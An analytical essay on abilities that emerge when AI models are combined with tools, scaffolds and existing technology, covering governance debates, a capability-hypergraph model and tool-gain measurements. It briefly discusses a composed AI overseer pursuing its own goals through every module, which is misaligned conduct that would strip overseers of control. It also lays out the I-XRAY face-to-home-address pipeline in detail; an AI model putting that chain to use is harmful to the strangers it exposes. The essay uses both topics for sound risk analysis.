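# New capabilities from joining AI tools to existing technology, and how to govern them

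## What the argument says and the terms it needs

A car's navigation unit has three main parts: a receiver that calculates the car's latitude and longitude from satellite signals, a database of roads, and a program that finds the shortest path through a network. The receiver provides only coordinates, the database doesn't include the car's position, and the program would work just as well on a railway or telephone network. Once an engineer connects them, the unit can direct a driver across an unfamiliar city, which none of the parts could do alone.

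The same thing happens when one of the parts is an AI model. A language model connected to a search engine, a camera or a laboratory robot can do things that neither could do alone. Some researchers and policy writers conclude that much of AI safety policy will tend to miss any dangerous abilities that come from connecting ordinary parts, because it relies on testing, monitoring and regulating models one at a time. Whether they are right depends on several separate claims, some better supported than others, and on a few terms that different fields use differently.

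### Parts, systems and the people who join them

A component is one part of a larger system, such as a model, a camera, a search index, a database or an instrument. When one component uses the output of another, the whole is a combined system, and anything it can do that none of its components can do alone is a joint capability. Joint capabilities are everywhere under this definition (a bicycle has one), so having one does not make a system unusual. People may also have done the joining themselves before the AI tool existed. For example, a passenger with a paper atlas could always direct a driver across a strange city, only more slowly. It is therefore often more useful to measure uplift, which is how much better people or systems perform a task with the AI tool than with what they had already.

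*Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently and can be built into many downstream products. The European Commission explains that a model becomes an AI system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. For example, the model behind a chatbot is a large file of numbers, to which the chatbot adds a web page, a memory of earlier conversations, some filters and probably a search function.

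A tool is a program, data source or device that a model can call on while it works. Usually the model writes a request in an agreed format, and the program around the model, called the scaffold, carries out the request and adds the result to the model's next input. An agent is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps in this way with little human direction. The Commission notes that "AI agent" has no legal definition, though people broadly agree that an agent must take in input from its environment and act on it. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing agents, divides an agent into a model, instructions, tools and memory. It uses "capability" only for the actions the whole agent can carry out on its own, such as running code or changing documents. This separation is sensible because knowing an agent's parts is not enough to know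 what they can do together.

The last term is "integrator", meaning whoever connects the components, who often made none of them. The Act's nearest term is "downstream provider", a provider of an AI system that integrates a model, whether its own or someone else's. But a provider under the Act markets a system or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. "Integrator" also covers someone who connects parts for a weekend project or a fraud without putting a name on the result.

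### How "dual-use" widened

People who worry about combined systems usually add that the parts are "dual-use", a term from export control. *Dual-use, quantum technologies, and responsible innovation* traces the term back no further than a 1993 article about weapons of mass destruction, whose writers already took the idea for granted. European governments had discussed common controls on dual-use goods since the 1980s and adopted the first EU legislation in 1994, according to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2021). The current EU rule covers items, including software and technology, that have both civil and military uses, according to EUR-Lex's summary. In practice, a government keeps a list, and a company needs a licence to export anything on it.

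Biologists broadened the term "dual use" from a contrast between civil and military uses to one between beneficial and harmful uses. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, a study of synthetic biology, describes a shift of concern from technologies to research and illustrates it with an influential American report of 2004, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*. The worry was now that a malicious reader might learn something from a legitimate experiment, whether or not any army was involved. *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (2023) finds nothing in the biologists' definition that would keep it from applying to AI. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) had already given both the older and the newer meaning in one sentence.

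The wider meaning is much less precise. Under the civil and military test, a lathe accurate enough for missile parts is dual-use and a telephone directory is not. Under the beneficial and harmful test, the directory also qualifies, along with every camera and search engine, so the label no longer distinguishes one technology from another. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal for an early-warning system, found no standard definition of a dual-use AI capability and borrowed one from a 2023 American executive order, which President Trump revoked in 2025. The order's definition required high performance at tasks that pose a *serious* risk to security or public health, for example by making it much easier for non-experts to build biological or chemical weapons. Without a severity threshold like this, calling the parts dual-use means only that they are ordinary.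 The 2018 paper on malicious use also cautions that states ran into difficulties when they tried to control cryptographic algorithms and network security tools through the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among some forty countries.

### Two things called "emergent"

AI researchers already use "emergent" for skills that improve suddenly as models get larger, rather than for capabilities that come from joining technologies. When developers train larger models with more data and computing power, average error tends to fall smoothly, but particular skills do not always improve so steadily. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a policy paper about the most capable models, lists modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi among the abilities that improved quite suddenly.

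Sceptics reply that the scoring makes the improvement look sudden. Suppose a correct answer needs ten symbols in a row, and a model gets each one right independently with probability *p*. An all-or-nothing test then gives an average score of *p*¹⁰. As *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score goes from 0.1% to 3% to 35%, and at 0.99 it is 90%. A test with partial credit would have shown steady improvement, because nothing in the model changed suddenly. Defenders of emergence can answer that the jump is real for a user who needs the whole answer, since a partly correct one is no use to them. Both sides can be right about this, but they still disagree about whether someone with a better measure could have predicted the skill.

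The argument about combined systems concerns a different case, in which someone connects a model to something else without enlarging or retraining it. *Frontier AI Regulation* compares the model to a carpenter, whose abilities vary with her tools, and observes that the abilities of the "total model-tool system" can grow while the model stays much the same. The dispute over scale does not affect this argument, because the navigation unit's directions are not an artefact of scoring.

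The arithmetic does carry over in one respect. If a calculator raises the reliability of each step in a ten-step task from 0.9 to 0.99, success on the whole task goes from 35% to 90%, and a pass-or-fail test may make this improvement in an existing ability look like a new ability. The two kinds of emergence also affect each other. In *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue that simple add-ons matter less as models improve, while complex scaffolds with many tools can gain more from a stronger model.

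### Drexler's services and the replies

The idea of building general ability from narrow parts entered the safety debate as a way to make AI less dangerous. In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, Drexler (2015) imagined a time when AI systems can improve AI systems and nobody understands the results. He proposed having such a system write the smallest program that could still learn anything (MDL stands for minimum description length). A program that small would have no room for vocabulary, geography or plans about the outside world. Engineers would then train each copy for one task, control what it reads, and reset it after every job so that it accumulates no information. Narrow specialists are of little use alone, so the engineers would combine them. In Drexler's example of an engineering system, one specialist talks and sketches with the customer, and another turns the conversation into a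 formal specification. Others generate designs and score them in simulation, and a curator stores the good ones.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) widened this into "comprehensive AI services". In this picture, general intelligence is an open-ended collection of task-focused services, including one that develops new services, and no single all-purpose agent has to exist. Much of the claimed safety advantage comes from ordinary engineering. Developers can test parts separately and together, reuse parts with a good record, and use independent parts to check one another.

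Everitt, Lea and Hutter warned of a problem with the 2015 proposal in *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018). They wrote that a system of tools might acquire the properties of an agent even if every subcomponent is a specialised tool. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that powerful services are hard to make safe one by one, while weak services are hard to combine into anything that competes with a unified agent. Many tasks are also hard to divide into separate services. Ngo gave the example of writing the essay itself, which required an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, updated along the way, that a separate "understanding service" could not easily pass to a "writing service". The system also needs an overseer to choose and direct the modules for each new job. To do this well, the overseer needs broad knowledge of the world and the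 ability to make long-term plans, and if it pursues goals of its own, it can use every module to do so.

Drexler had conceded before any of them that harmless parts can make a harmful whole. In his 2015 report he mentioned "the possibility of composing safe components to build risky systems" and said outright that the report's techniques cannot ensure safety by themselves. In his 2019 report he warned that coupled services may develop agent-like behaviour that nobody intended, and he saw no sharp line between safe services and unsafe agents. Nobody in this exchange denied the possibility, but they disagreed about how often it would happen and whether a modular design makes it easier to manage. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) has since given a formal proof of the possibility, and others have extended it to general intelligence assembled from many agents.

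Later developments do not fit either side's view especially well. Drexler's safety case relied on components narrow enough for engineers to bound what they could do. Most combined systems today have the modular structure he described, but they are built around a general-purpose model, which engineers cannot bound in the way he hoped.

### The argument, and what would count against it

Goemans and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, give the fullest current statement of the argument. They argue against "model-level governance", which assumes that a model's abilities come mainly from the computing power and data used to train it. They sort gains from other sources into three kinds: inference gain (extra computing while the model answers), systems gain (scaffolds, tools and narrow fine-tuning), and asset gain (restricted data, expertise or hardware).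 The argument, limited to gains from joining parts, is as follows.

1. The parts are lawful and widely available, and each has ordinary uses.
2. Joined, they do something new that none of them does alone.
3. Joining is cheap and can happen after the model's release.
4. So tests of single models, monitoring by single firms and bans on named technologies miss the joint capability.

Premise 1 fails if even one part of a system is scarce. If a system works only with classified data on software flaws, or with a machine that needs an export licence, then whoever controls access to that part controls the system, however common the other parts are. Goemans and colleagues accept that asset gain is a problem only with the few actors who hold such assets. A proprietary model behind a login is an intermediate case, since anyone can use it but the company can cut off a customer. No one can cut off access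 to an open-weight model, because its parameters are public and anyone can run or alter it unobserved. The smart-glasses project, which identified strangers by their faces, used only parts on public sale, so premise 1 holds there. For other systems, the premise has to be checked for each part.

People often assert Premise 2 without the comparison needed to support it. That comparison requires trying the same task with the model alone, with a competent person using the existing technology without AI, and with the joined system. If either of the first two comes close to the third, joining added little. Goemans and colleagues say that most systems built on leading models do not advance the frontier of what AI can do. Their main counterexample is Big Sleep, a Google system that gave a language model a code browser and a debugger. They call it the first language-model agent to discover a zero-day,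 a software flaw unknown to the people who would have to fix it.

They also acknowledge an objection to their own argument: Big Sleep and similar demonstrations used models at or near the frontier, so the model may still be the part that matters. They answer that joining AI tools to existing technology lets more people reach dangerous outcomes, even if the best achievable result does not improve. That is plausible, but it is a different claim from "does something new", and evidence for it would have to show who succeeds and how many people do, rather than what the best system can do.

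The evidence relevant to premise 3 is how much time, money and skill it takes to combine the parts. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that earlier systems could already learn, plan and act, and that general-purpose models make some of these functions easier to connect. Consistent with this, *Frontier AI Regulation* lists enhancements that need few resources: asking a model to reason step by step, giving it a calculator and a search engine with a handful of examples, and using a ready-made library to build it into a larger program. Elaborate scaffolds need more. Goemans and colleagues grant that building and testing them takes expertise and computing power, but add that a method spreads freely once somebody knows it. Premise 3 would look weak if competent outsiders, given all the parts, regularly failed to reproduce a dangerous combination, or if developers' own testing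 before release had already found the combinations that later mattered.

The conclusion covers three measures, which would fail for different reasons. One problem with testing is the number of combinations. Twenty tools form 190 pairs and more than a million sets of two or more, and no developer will try them all, although most would be useless. Other problems with testing don't come from joining tools. CFG's *AI governance challenges part 1* explains that if a model never lies in a hundred tests, we learn only that it did not lie in those tests, and this is true even of a model with no tools. If tests of a model with standard tools reliably predicted what outsiders later achieved, that would count against the claim that such tests miss joint capabilities. Monitoring by single firms fails when each firm sees only a fragment that looks harmless. But a firm that hosts the model issuing every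 command may see far more, and a record of such firms catching dangerous combinations would be strong evidence that monitoring by single firms can work.

A ban that names a part is easy to evade, but a law can cover whole systems instead. The EU AI Act attaches duties to AI systems as well as to models, and its definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse includes "interaction with other systems, including other AI systems". The conclusion is therefore too strong as a claim about drafting, though enforcement is a separate and harder matter. Goemans and colleagues are more careful than the four-step version. They say that model-level measures become less effective as other gains grow and need other measures alongside them, but they do not propose dropping them. Joining technologies can also help a defender, since each connection is a place to intervene. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes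 that restricted permissions can limit what a system does, whatever plan the model has produced.

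## Describing a combined system and what it can reach

Someone has to write down what is in a combined system before anyone can judge it. One procedure has four steps: list the components, note what each needs and produces, write a rule for every case in which several things together produce something new, and apply the rules until they yield nothing further. The car's navigation unit needs only one rule, that the receiver, the road database and the route-finding program together produce directions. Nobody needs the procedure for three components, but when there are thirty, bought from different suppliers by people who have never met, it can reveal an outcome that no one had in mind.

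### Rules with several inputs

Engineers often draw a system as boxes joined by arrows. An arrow from one box to another means that having the first is enough to get the second, so two arrows into the same box mean that either source is enough, even when the system needs both. A hyperedge can show this joint requirement because it is an arrow with several starting points that applies only when all of them are present.

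In *Safety is Non-Compositional*, Cosimo Spera of the company Minerva CQ describes AI systems with arrows of this sort. A capability hypergraph is a pair (V, R), where V is a finite set of capabilities and R is a set of rules. Each rule is a pair (S, T): once every capability in S is present, the rule fires and adds every capability in T. For a starting set A, the closure cl(A) is the smallest set that contains A and that no rule can enlarge. To compute it, start with

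C₀ = A

and in each round let

Cᵢ₊₁ = Cᵢ together with T, for every rule (S, T) with S ⊆ Cᵢ,

stopping when a round adds nothing. In Spera's example, a travel-booking system starts with two capabilities, reading a customer's request and looking up the customer's profile. Eight rules take it to all twelve capabilities in five rounds. The last to arrive is a discounted package, which needs the flight, the hotel and the insurance together. The calculation is fast even for large systems, because a computer can count the missing inputs for each rule and fire the rule when the count reaches zero.

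To ask about danger, an assessor marks some capabilities as forbidden. A starting set is safe if its closure contains none of them. Spera's theorem is that two safe sets can have an unsafe union, and the proof needs only three elements. Let V = {u₁, u₂, f}, let f be forbidden, and let the only rule be that u₁ and u₂ together yield f. Then:

- cl({u₁}) = {u₁}, which is safe, because u₂ is missing.
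- cl({u₂}) = {u₂}, which is safe, because u₁ is missing.
- cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}, which is unsafe.

The proof depends on the rule having two inputs. If every rule had only one input, we could trace f back step by step to a single starting capability, and whichever system had that capability could have reached f alone.

Spera calls the counterexample "intentionally minimal" and grants that the observation behind it is not new. Security researchers have studied for decades how people combine permissions to gain access that nobody meant to give them. In a follow-up, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026), Spera shows that these hypergraphs are equivalent to the simplest fragment of Datalog, a rule language from database research, and that any system with "both of these" rules behaves the same way. This is useful in practice because database researchers already know how to update such a calculation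 after a small change without starting again. Spera has a commercial interest in the framework and discloses a provisional patent on the methods.

None of this affects the small theorem, but two of the larger claims around it are mistaken. Spera states that adding capabilities brings diminishing returns, and uses this to guarantee good results for a system that acquires capabilities one at a time, always taking the most useful next. The three-element example contradicts the claim of diminishing returns because, starting from nothing, u₁ and u₂ each add one capability alone but add three together.

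The other mistake concerns minimally unsafe sets, which are unsafe but become safe if they lose any one member. An assessor would like a complete list of them, since a combination is unsafe exactly when it contains one. A computer can quickly check whether a set is minimally unsafe by computing one closure for the whole set and one more with each member left out. Spera wrongly classes this problem as coNP-complete, which would make it almost certainly intractable for large systems. The full list can be very long, though. If an outcome needs twenty ingredients and each has two alternative sources, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, minimally unsafe sets.

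The paper also reports that 383 of 900 task records (42.6%) had at least one step that needed several earlier results at once, such as booking a flight only after checking both the price and the visa. The figure is easy to misread, because it measures how common such records are rather than how dangerous. Spera took the records from two public benchmarks in which language models use several tools, and the rate was 47.4% in one and 36.5% in the other. An automatic rule identified the dependencies, and a tenth of the records were checked by hand. A replication on two more benchmarks was still pending. In the follow-up, Spera attributes the same 42.6% to sessions in a telecoms deployment, which does not fit the first paper's account of where the records came from.

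### The procedure applied to I-XRAY

The smart-glasses project is small enough to work through step by step. In September 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, posted a video of themselves greeting strangers with facts about the strangers' lives. One of them, Kashif Hoda, was waiting for a train near Harvard Square when Nguyen asked him for directions. A few minutes later Nguyen came back and asked whether he was the person who worked on Muslim minorities in India. Hoda, a former journalist, had written about marginalised communities there. According to *The glasses that know your name* (2024), a New York Times report republished by The Star, he had not noticed the small light that shows when the glasses are recording. A month later, he learned what had happened when a friend told him about the video.

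Nguyen and Ardayfio (2024), in *I-XRAY*, list the parts and what each contributes. A fifth service returned fragments of Social Security numbers, but the first four are enough to reach a home address:

| Component | Needs | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| Camera glasses | a face in view | a photograph |
| Face search engine | a photograph | addresses of web pages showing the same face |
| Language model | the text of those pages | a likely name and occupation |
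| People-search database | a name | a home address, phone number and relatives |

Each row is a rule with two inputs, the component itself and the thing it needs. Four components have 2⁴ = 16 subsets, counting the empty one. Eight of these lack the camera, so they produce nothing from a stranger's face. Four have the camera but no face search engine, and produce only a photograph. Two have the camera and the face search engine but no language model, and produce only a list of web pages. One lacks only the people-search database, and produces a name but no home address. Only the full set produces a home address.

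The table leaves out the program that joins the parts. As Engadget's *Students used Meta's smart glasses to automatically dox strangers via Instagram streams* explains, the glasses streamed video to Instagram, a computer program detected faces in the stream, and the results went to an app on the students' phones. Spera's framework does not represent this work, because it treats anyone who has the parts as having already connected them. This simplification makes little difference here. The students wrote the code in four days, and Reason's *Glasses Equipped with Facial Recognition Are in Our Future* reports that the glasses cost $300 and a basic face-search subscription costs about $30 a month. Nguyen and Ardayfio withheld their code, but this may not delay a competent imitator by much more than four days.

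A yes-or-no answer about what a system can reach also doesn't show how well the system works. The students told the Times that identification took about a minute and a half and succeeded on about a third of the people they tried. Four independent steps that each worked three times in four would give a similar rate, since 0.75⁴ is about 0.32. Real failures are probably not independent, because a person with many photographs online tends to have a lot of text online too. Spera leaves such correlated failures as an open problem. The closure also doesn't measure time. In Context's *Are face-scanning smart glasses a problem or prophecy?*, the students estimate that a company with full control of the camera feed and the database could cut the process to ten seconds.

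### Where an intervention would bite

Most of these parts have substitutes, but the count of one subset in sixteen assumes that none do. Nguyen and Ardayfio write that any hidden camera or a discreet phone picture would have the same effect, and that their system would be just as dangerous if smart glasses did not exist. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, made much the same point in defending the company. The glasses mainly add stealth. A brighter recording light would warn some people that somebody was filming them, but it would not change any later step.

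A human reader could also replace the language model. The model reads the pages that the face search returns and works out whose face it is, which a person could do in an evening. The students credit the model with making the process fully automatic. That matters for scale, because reading a dozen pages to identify one stranger is tedious, and no one could do it for everyone on a train. For someone interested in a single stranger, the model adds speed but very little reach. A safety test of the model alone would have found no ability more alarming than reading, and a developer that blocked the model from extracting names from web pages would break many ordinary uses.

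If a phone camera and a patient reader are always available, four of the sixteen subsets are enough to find a stranger's home address from their face. These are the subsets that contain both the face search engine and the people-search database.

*Face Recognition and Privacy in the Age of Augmented Reality* (Acquisti, Gross and Stutzman, 2014) describes an older system, an iPhone app that was part of work first presented in 2011. The app sent a photograph to a server, which compared it with Facebook profile pictures, took a name from the best match, and queried people-search services for a date of birth and previous residences. This chain was shorter, with no need for a language model or a human reader, because the faces in its index already had names attached. The students' face search engine returned pages that a person or program had to read.

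Acquisti and colleagues tested the matching step on campus with webcam photographs of 93 people. For about 31% of them, the software found a profile photo that three independent graders all agreed showed the same person. That is close to the students' one in three, but the older system had an easier task because the photographs were posed and it searched faces from only one college's network.

The face index is the hardest part to replace. Nguyen and Ardayfio name only two major, accurate face search engines, PimEyes and FaceCheck.id, and found PimEyes more effective. LISNews' *Meta smart glasses can be used to dox anyone in seconds* reports that when someone tried I-XRAY on Joseph Cox, a reporter at the news site 404 Media, it failed because Cox had opted out of PimEyes. Removing him from that one index was enough to stop the system from identifying him, although every other part still worked.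 The index's operator can also refuse customers. *Could Strangers Become a Thing of the Past?* (Henkel and Kremer, 2024) reports that PimEyes has blocked access from 27 countries, citing worries that governments could use it against dissidents.

An index of faces from across the web is far harder to build than one of a small population, but a stalker on a campus does not need the larger one. Acquisti and colleagues used commercial software and rented computing power to work with 353,234 faces from one college's Facebook network and about 111,000 from profiles linked to one city. The students also conceded to Henkel and Kremer that private engines with no opt-out could take PimEyes's place. Controls on existing indexes, short of the outright ban on face search that some campaigners want, would therefore stop casual users but do less against someone determined to build an index of a small population.

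People-search databases are less concentrated. Nguyen and Ardayfio list several, each with its own opt-out page, so removing an address from one may achieve little. A law limiting what all such sites may publish would block the last step and also protect people whose names a stalker had learned another way. Nguyen told Henkel and Kremer that he hoped the project would push the government to change its policy on public databases.

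The hypergraph is awkward for describing these safeguards. In Spera's framework, adding a capability can never make an unsafe system safe, so an opt-out or a filter cannot be represented as an added component. The assessor has to delete the rule for the step the safeguard is meant to stop, then judge separately how reliably the safeguard would stop that step in practice.

### Whether anyone foresaw it

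Context reported that the glasses had raised concern about "the unforeseen risks of AI and mixing of existing technologies". People often talk about joint capabilities this way, and they are partly right, because a closure contains only what follows from rules that somebody has written down. It can reveal a consequence that everyone overlooked, but it cannot supply a missing rule, and a description that lacks a rule may make a dangerous system look safe. General-purpose models make such gaps likely because nobody can fully list which inputs they can turn into which outputs. Describing such a model as "text in, text out" is accurate but too general to be useful.

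I-XRAY, however, did not surprise the technology industry. Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, described something very close to it in May 2011, when he warned that someone would soon be able to point a camera at people walking down the street and see who each of them was (Moe, 2011, *"Too creepy for Google" barrier somehow met*). Schmidt considered this too creepy even for Google. *Google: Facial Recognition Too Creepy for Us* (Newser, 2011) reports that he also predicted "some company" would cross the line.

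Google had built a system that could identify people in photographs. "We actually built that technology and we withheld it," Schmidt told a conference on 31 May, as quoted in Consumer Watchdog's *Should you believe what Eric Schmidt says, or what Google does?*. According to the Star Tribune, he later told a University of Minnesota audience that the system had a 50% chance of identifying a person photographed from the front if at least 13 pictures of that person were online.

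Academics also foresaw this. In an August 2011 press release, *Face Recognition Software, Social Media Sites Increase Privacy Risks*, Carnegie Mellon University warned that anyone with a smartphone and an internet connection might one day recognise us on the street. By 2014 Acquisti and colleagues expected search engines for faces and cheap cameras in glasses. They noted that Google had already banned face-recognition apps from Glass, its smart glasses.

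Meta, which makes the glasses the students used, had built an early prototype with face recognition and held it back over legal and ethical concerns, according to The Star. The privacy association IAPP relates that in 2021 Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told staff that identifying a person at a dinner party in this way was "hugely controversial". (Meta has since put face-recognition code into the glasses' phone app, though a spokesman quoted in TechCentral.ie's *Meta secretly added facial recognition to its smart glasses* said that nothing had shipped to consumers.)

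One case cannot show that joint capabilities are foreseeable in general. Old predictions that came true are much easier to find thanIt is to count the combinations that experts predicted but never saw, or those that arrived without warning. Schmidt also foresaw an outcome, putting a name to any face, rather than a particular system with a chatbot connecting the parts. But an assessor can start with an outcome, mark it as forbidden, and work backwards to the parts that would produce it. Foresight was also unevenly spread. Nguyen told Henkel and Kremer that almost nobody the students spoke to before posting the video had heard of PimEyes or knew that a name could lead to a home address.

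If companies had known about this product for thirteen years, the fact that two students could build it in four days is better explained by its parts having different owners than by a lack of foresight. Google could decide against the whole product in 2011 because it had built all of it. *Why Silicon Valley hasn't released face search engines* (Allyn, 2023) describes how smaller companies then stepped in, with PimEyes offering face search on the open web and Clearview AI selling it to law enforcement. After that, nobody had to approve the whole combination, because each company decided only about its own part.

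The companies' replies to the video fit this explanation. Meta's spokesperson told Context that the students were using publicly available software that would work with photos from any camera, and Meta's terms, which it sent to Engadget, make the wearer responsible for obtaining any consent the law requires. Giorgi Gobronidze, the head of PimEyes, said that publishers are responsible for the content, not the search engines that index it, and he criticised the students for misusing the technology. Each company had a point about its own part. PimEyes did take some responsibility by blocking the students' accounts, and it said it had added safeguards, though apparently only after the students had shown publicly how to do it.

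## Testing combinations before release and measuring what they add

To find combinations like I-XRAY before outsiders do, a developer needs a way to tell whether joining two parts has added anything and a way to choose which of the many possible combinations to try.

### What joining adds

The tester gives the same tasks to the model alone, to the tool alone and to the two together. The joint gain is then

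G = S(model + tool) − max(S(model), S(tool)),

where S is the score on those tasks. The gain is zero if one part does just as well alone, and negative if the parts get in each other's way.

Suppose a museum collects 100 questions from visitors, such as which paintings by women it bought before 1950. A language model that has never seen the museum's catalogue answers 15 correctly. The catalogue's keyword search, judged on its first result, answers 40. The model with access to the search answers 85, so the joint gain is 85 − 40 = 45 points. Comparing the joint system only with the model would give a gain of 70 points, but the search alone already scores 25 points higher than the model.

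Even a gain of 45 may overstate how much is new. The model and the search may answer different questions correctly, so a visitor who always knew which to trust could get up to 55 right without joining them. So at least 30 of the 85 correct answers are to questions that neither part got right alone. Those 30 are the best evidence of a joint capability, and a tester can find them only by recording the results for each question. With 100 questions, the standard error of this gain is about 6 points, so chance could easily explain a gain of 5 but not one of 45.

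As with the smart glasses, the tester also needs to compare the combined system with people. If a curator using the same keyword search answers 90 correctly in an afternoon, joining the parts has added only speed.

### A common unit for different gains

A gain of 45 points on museum questions is hard to compare with a gain of 10 points on a mathematics test. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Evaluators add the tool to a model trained with computing power C and measure the new score. They then estimate C′, the computing power needed to reach that score by training a bigger model without the tool. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. A value of 5 means that the tool raised the score as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and a value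 of 1 means that it added nothing.

One of their examples is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters. Its developers had trained it a little further, or "fine-tuned" it, to call a calculator, a question-answering system, a search engine, a translation system and a calendar. On tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates, it beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. Davidson and colleagues put the training compute at about 1.5 × 10²² operations for Toolformer and 3.1 × 10²³ for GPT-3, so

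C′/C > (3.1 × 10²³) / (1.5 × 10²²) ≈ 20.

This is a lower bound because the smaller model outperformed the larger one. The fine-tuning took about 0.1% as much compute as the original training. On some tasks, the five tools were worth more than a twentyfold increase in training, but they did not significantly improve Toolformer's translation, even though one of them was a translator.

Most of the enhancements in the survey had a gain above 5, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The survey also covered prompting methods and ways of choosing among several answers. Some of the highest gains came from combining enhancements. A small version of GPT-3 improved more from a web browser and a method for picking its best answer than from a 220-fold increase in training compute. Davidson and colleagues suspected that stacking enhancements brings diminishing returns,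 but had too little data to check.

These ratios are rough. Toolformer and GPT-3 came from different model families with different training data, which may account for some of the difference. Other estimates rest on very few data points. In one case, an agent scaffold raised a score by 39 points, while a tenfold increase in training compute had raised it by 15. If scores rise steadily with each tenfold increase, the scaffold's gain is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 10^(39/15), or about 400, but only two measurements support that assumption. A ratio may also be high only because extra training does little for that particular test.

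The measure fails when no bare model can do the task, because C′ doesn't exist. No language model can browse the web or run a chemical synthesis without something connected to it, however much its developer spends on training. Compute-equivalent gain therefore works best for improvements in abilities that models already have, and it can't be used for the clearest joint capabilities. It also leaves out the tool's own score. The 2023 figures do support the claim that adding tools can cost far less than training a larger model.

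### Current models with and without tools

Those ratios shouldn't be applied to current models, but newer scores allow a simpler comparison. The technical report on Claude Fable 5.1, from the AI company Anthropic, gives results with and without tools for several tests. (Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2.) The ArXivMath scores are for Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards.

| Test | What the model does | Without tools | With tools |
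|---|---|---|---|
| Chartography | reads values from specialised charts | 42.6% | 86.2% |
| BenchCAD | writes code to reproduce a machine part from pictures | 0.437 | 0.843 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | answers expert questions in dozens of subjects | 60.9% | 65.0% |
| ArXivMath | solves problems taken from recent research papers | 91.3% | 93.9% |
| GDP.pdf | answers professional questions about long documents | 85.4% | 85.1% |

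The BenchCAD score measures how closely the model's part overlaps with the original, and 1 is a perfect match. Two ordinary tools, a program for cropping images and a workspace where the model could run code, roughly doubled the score on this test and on Chartography. Neither tool can read a chart by itself, so the tool-alone score is presumably close to zero and the joint gain on Chartography is about 44 points. The tools help partly because the model can use them to enlarge a detail, or to draw its machine part and compare it with the picture.

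On Humanity's Last Exam, tools that included web search added only 4 points. The test uses questions chosen so that a quick search would not answer them. On GDP.pdf, the tools made no difference, since the model could already read the documents. A developer who had tried only the last three tests might have decided that tools hardly matter to this model.

Goemans and colleagues expected simple add-ons to matter less as models improve, and the evidence for this is mixed. On Chartography, tools added less to models that scored higher without them, with gains of 53 points for Claude Opus 5, 48 for Fable 5 and 44 for Fable 5.1. BenchCAD does not show this pattern. A clearer example comes from Artvoice's *Fable 5 Is Anthropic's Most Capable AI Model Ever Released*, which reports that earlier Claude models could play Pokémon FireRed only with extra programs that supplied maps and navigation aids,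 while Fable 5 finished the game from screenshots. A smaller gain from add-ons does not by itself show that risk has fallen, because it can mean that the model alone now does what once took a combination.

### The same model in different scaffolds

The scaffold is a component too, and changing it can matter as much as adding a tool. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests of one OpenAI model in two scaffolds on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules the player has to work out. In the standard scaffold, the model keeps only the notes it selects to carry forward. The other scaffold uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and to compress long histories. The model's best score was 62.7% in the standard scaffold and 99.9% in OpenAI's, and the higher-scoring run also cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000.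 With the model set to low reasoning effort, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0% respectively.

OpenAI's scaffold gave the model no new source of information about the games and only let it keep more of its own work. ARC Prize has good reason to use the standard scaffold, because it compares models from different companies under the same conditions. But a safety tester wants to know what a competent outsider could achieve, and outsiders will not restrict themselves to the standard scaffold.

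The gap is sometimes smaller. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds across five models on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that require browsing, reading files and multi-step reasoning. One scaffold alternated between thinking and acting, another split the work among a planner, an actor and a reviewer, and the third wrote a full plan before acting. Claude Opus 4.7 had the largest gap between its best and worst scaffolds, 28 points on the harder tasks. That figure excludes attempts affected by a software defect, and counting them as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. For GPT-5.5, the gap was only 4 points on the easier tasks and 6 on the harder ones.

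Before collecting the data, Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds, but on the harder tasks the strongest of the three Anthropic models gained the most. The simple loop had different tools from the other two scaffolds, so some of the 28 points may come from the tools. This makes it harder to tell which component mattered, but in either case it was not the model.

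Small tests can exaggerate these effects. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing the scaffold moved one model's score by 0.267 on a set of 15 customer-service tasks. That is a difference of four tasks, and the score varied by about two tasks between runs by chance alone.

Scaffolds can also matter when their total scores are the same. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% on 39 tasks with each of two scaffolds. Each scaffold solved six tasks that the other did not, so together they solved 38 of the 39. Some of this gain is probably luck, and a second attempt with the same scaffold might also have helped. But someone who can try both scaffolds and recognise a correct answer has a much more capable system than either score indicates.

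*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends testing a model across several scaffolds. The similarity between model rankings under different scaffolds varied widely across benchmarks, from 0.15 to 0.85, where higher values mean more similar rankings. A developer therefore can't assume that the scaffold that worked best on a coding test will also work best on a web browsing test.

### Choosing which combinations to try

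Twenty tools form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. Counting groups of every size, there are about a million possible combinations, and testing each for an hour would take about 120 years.

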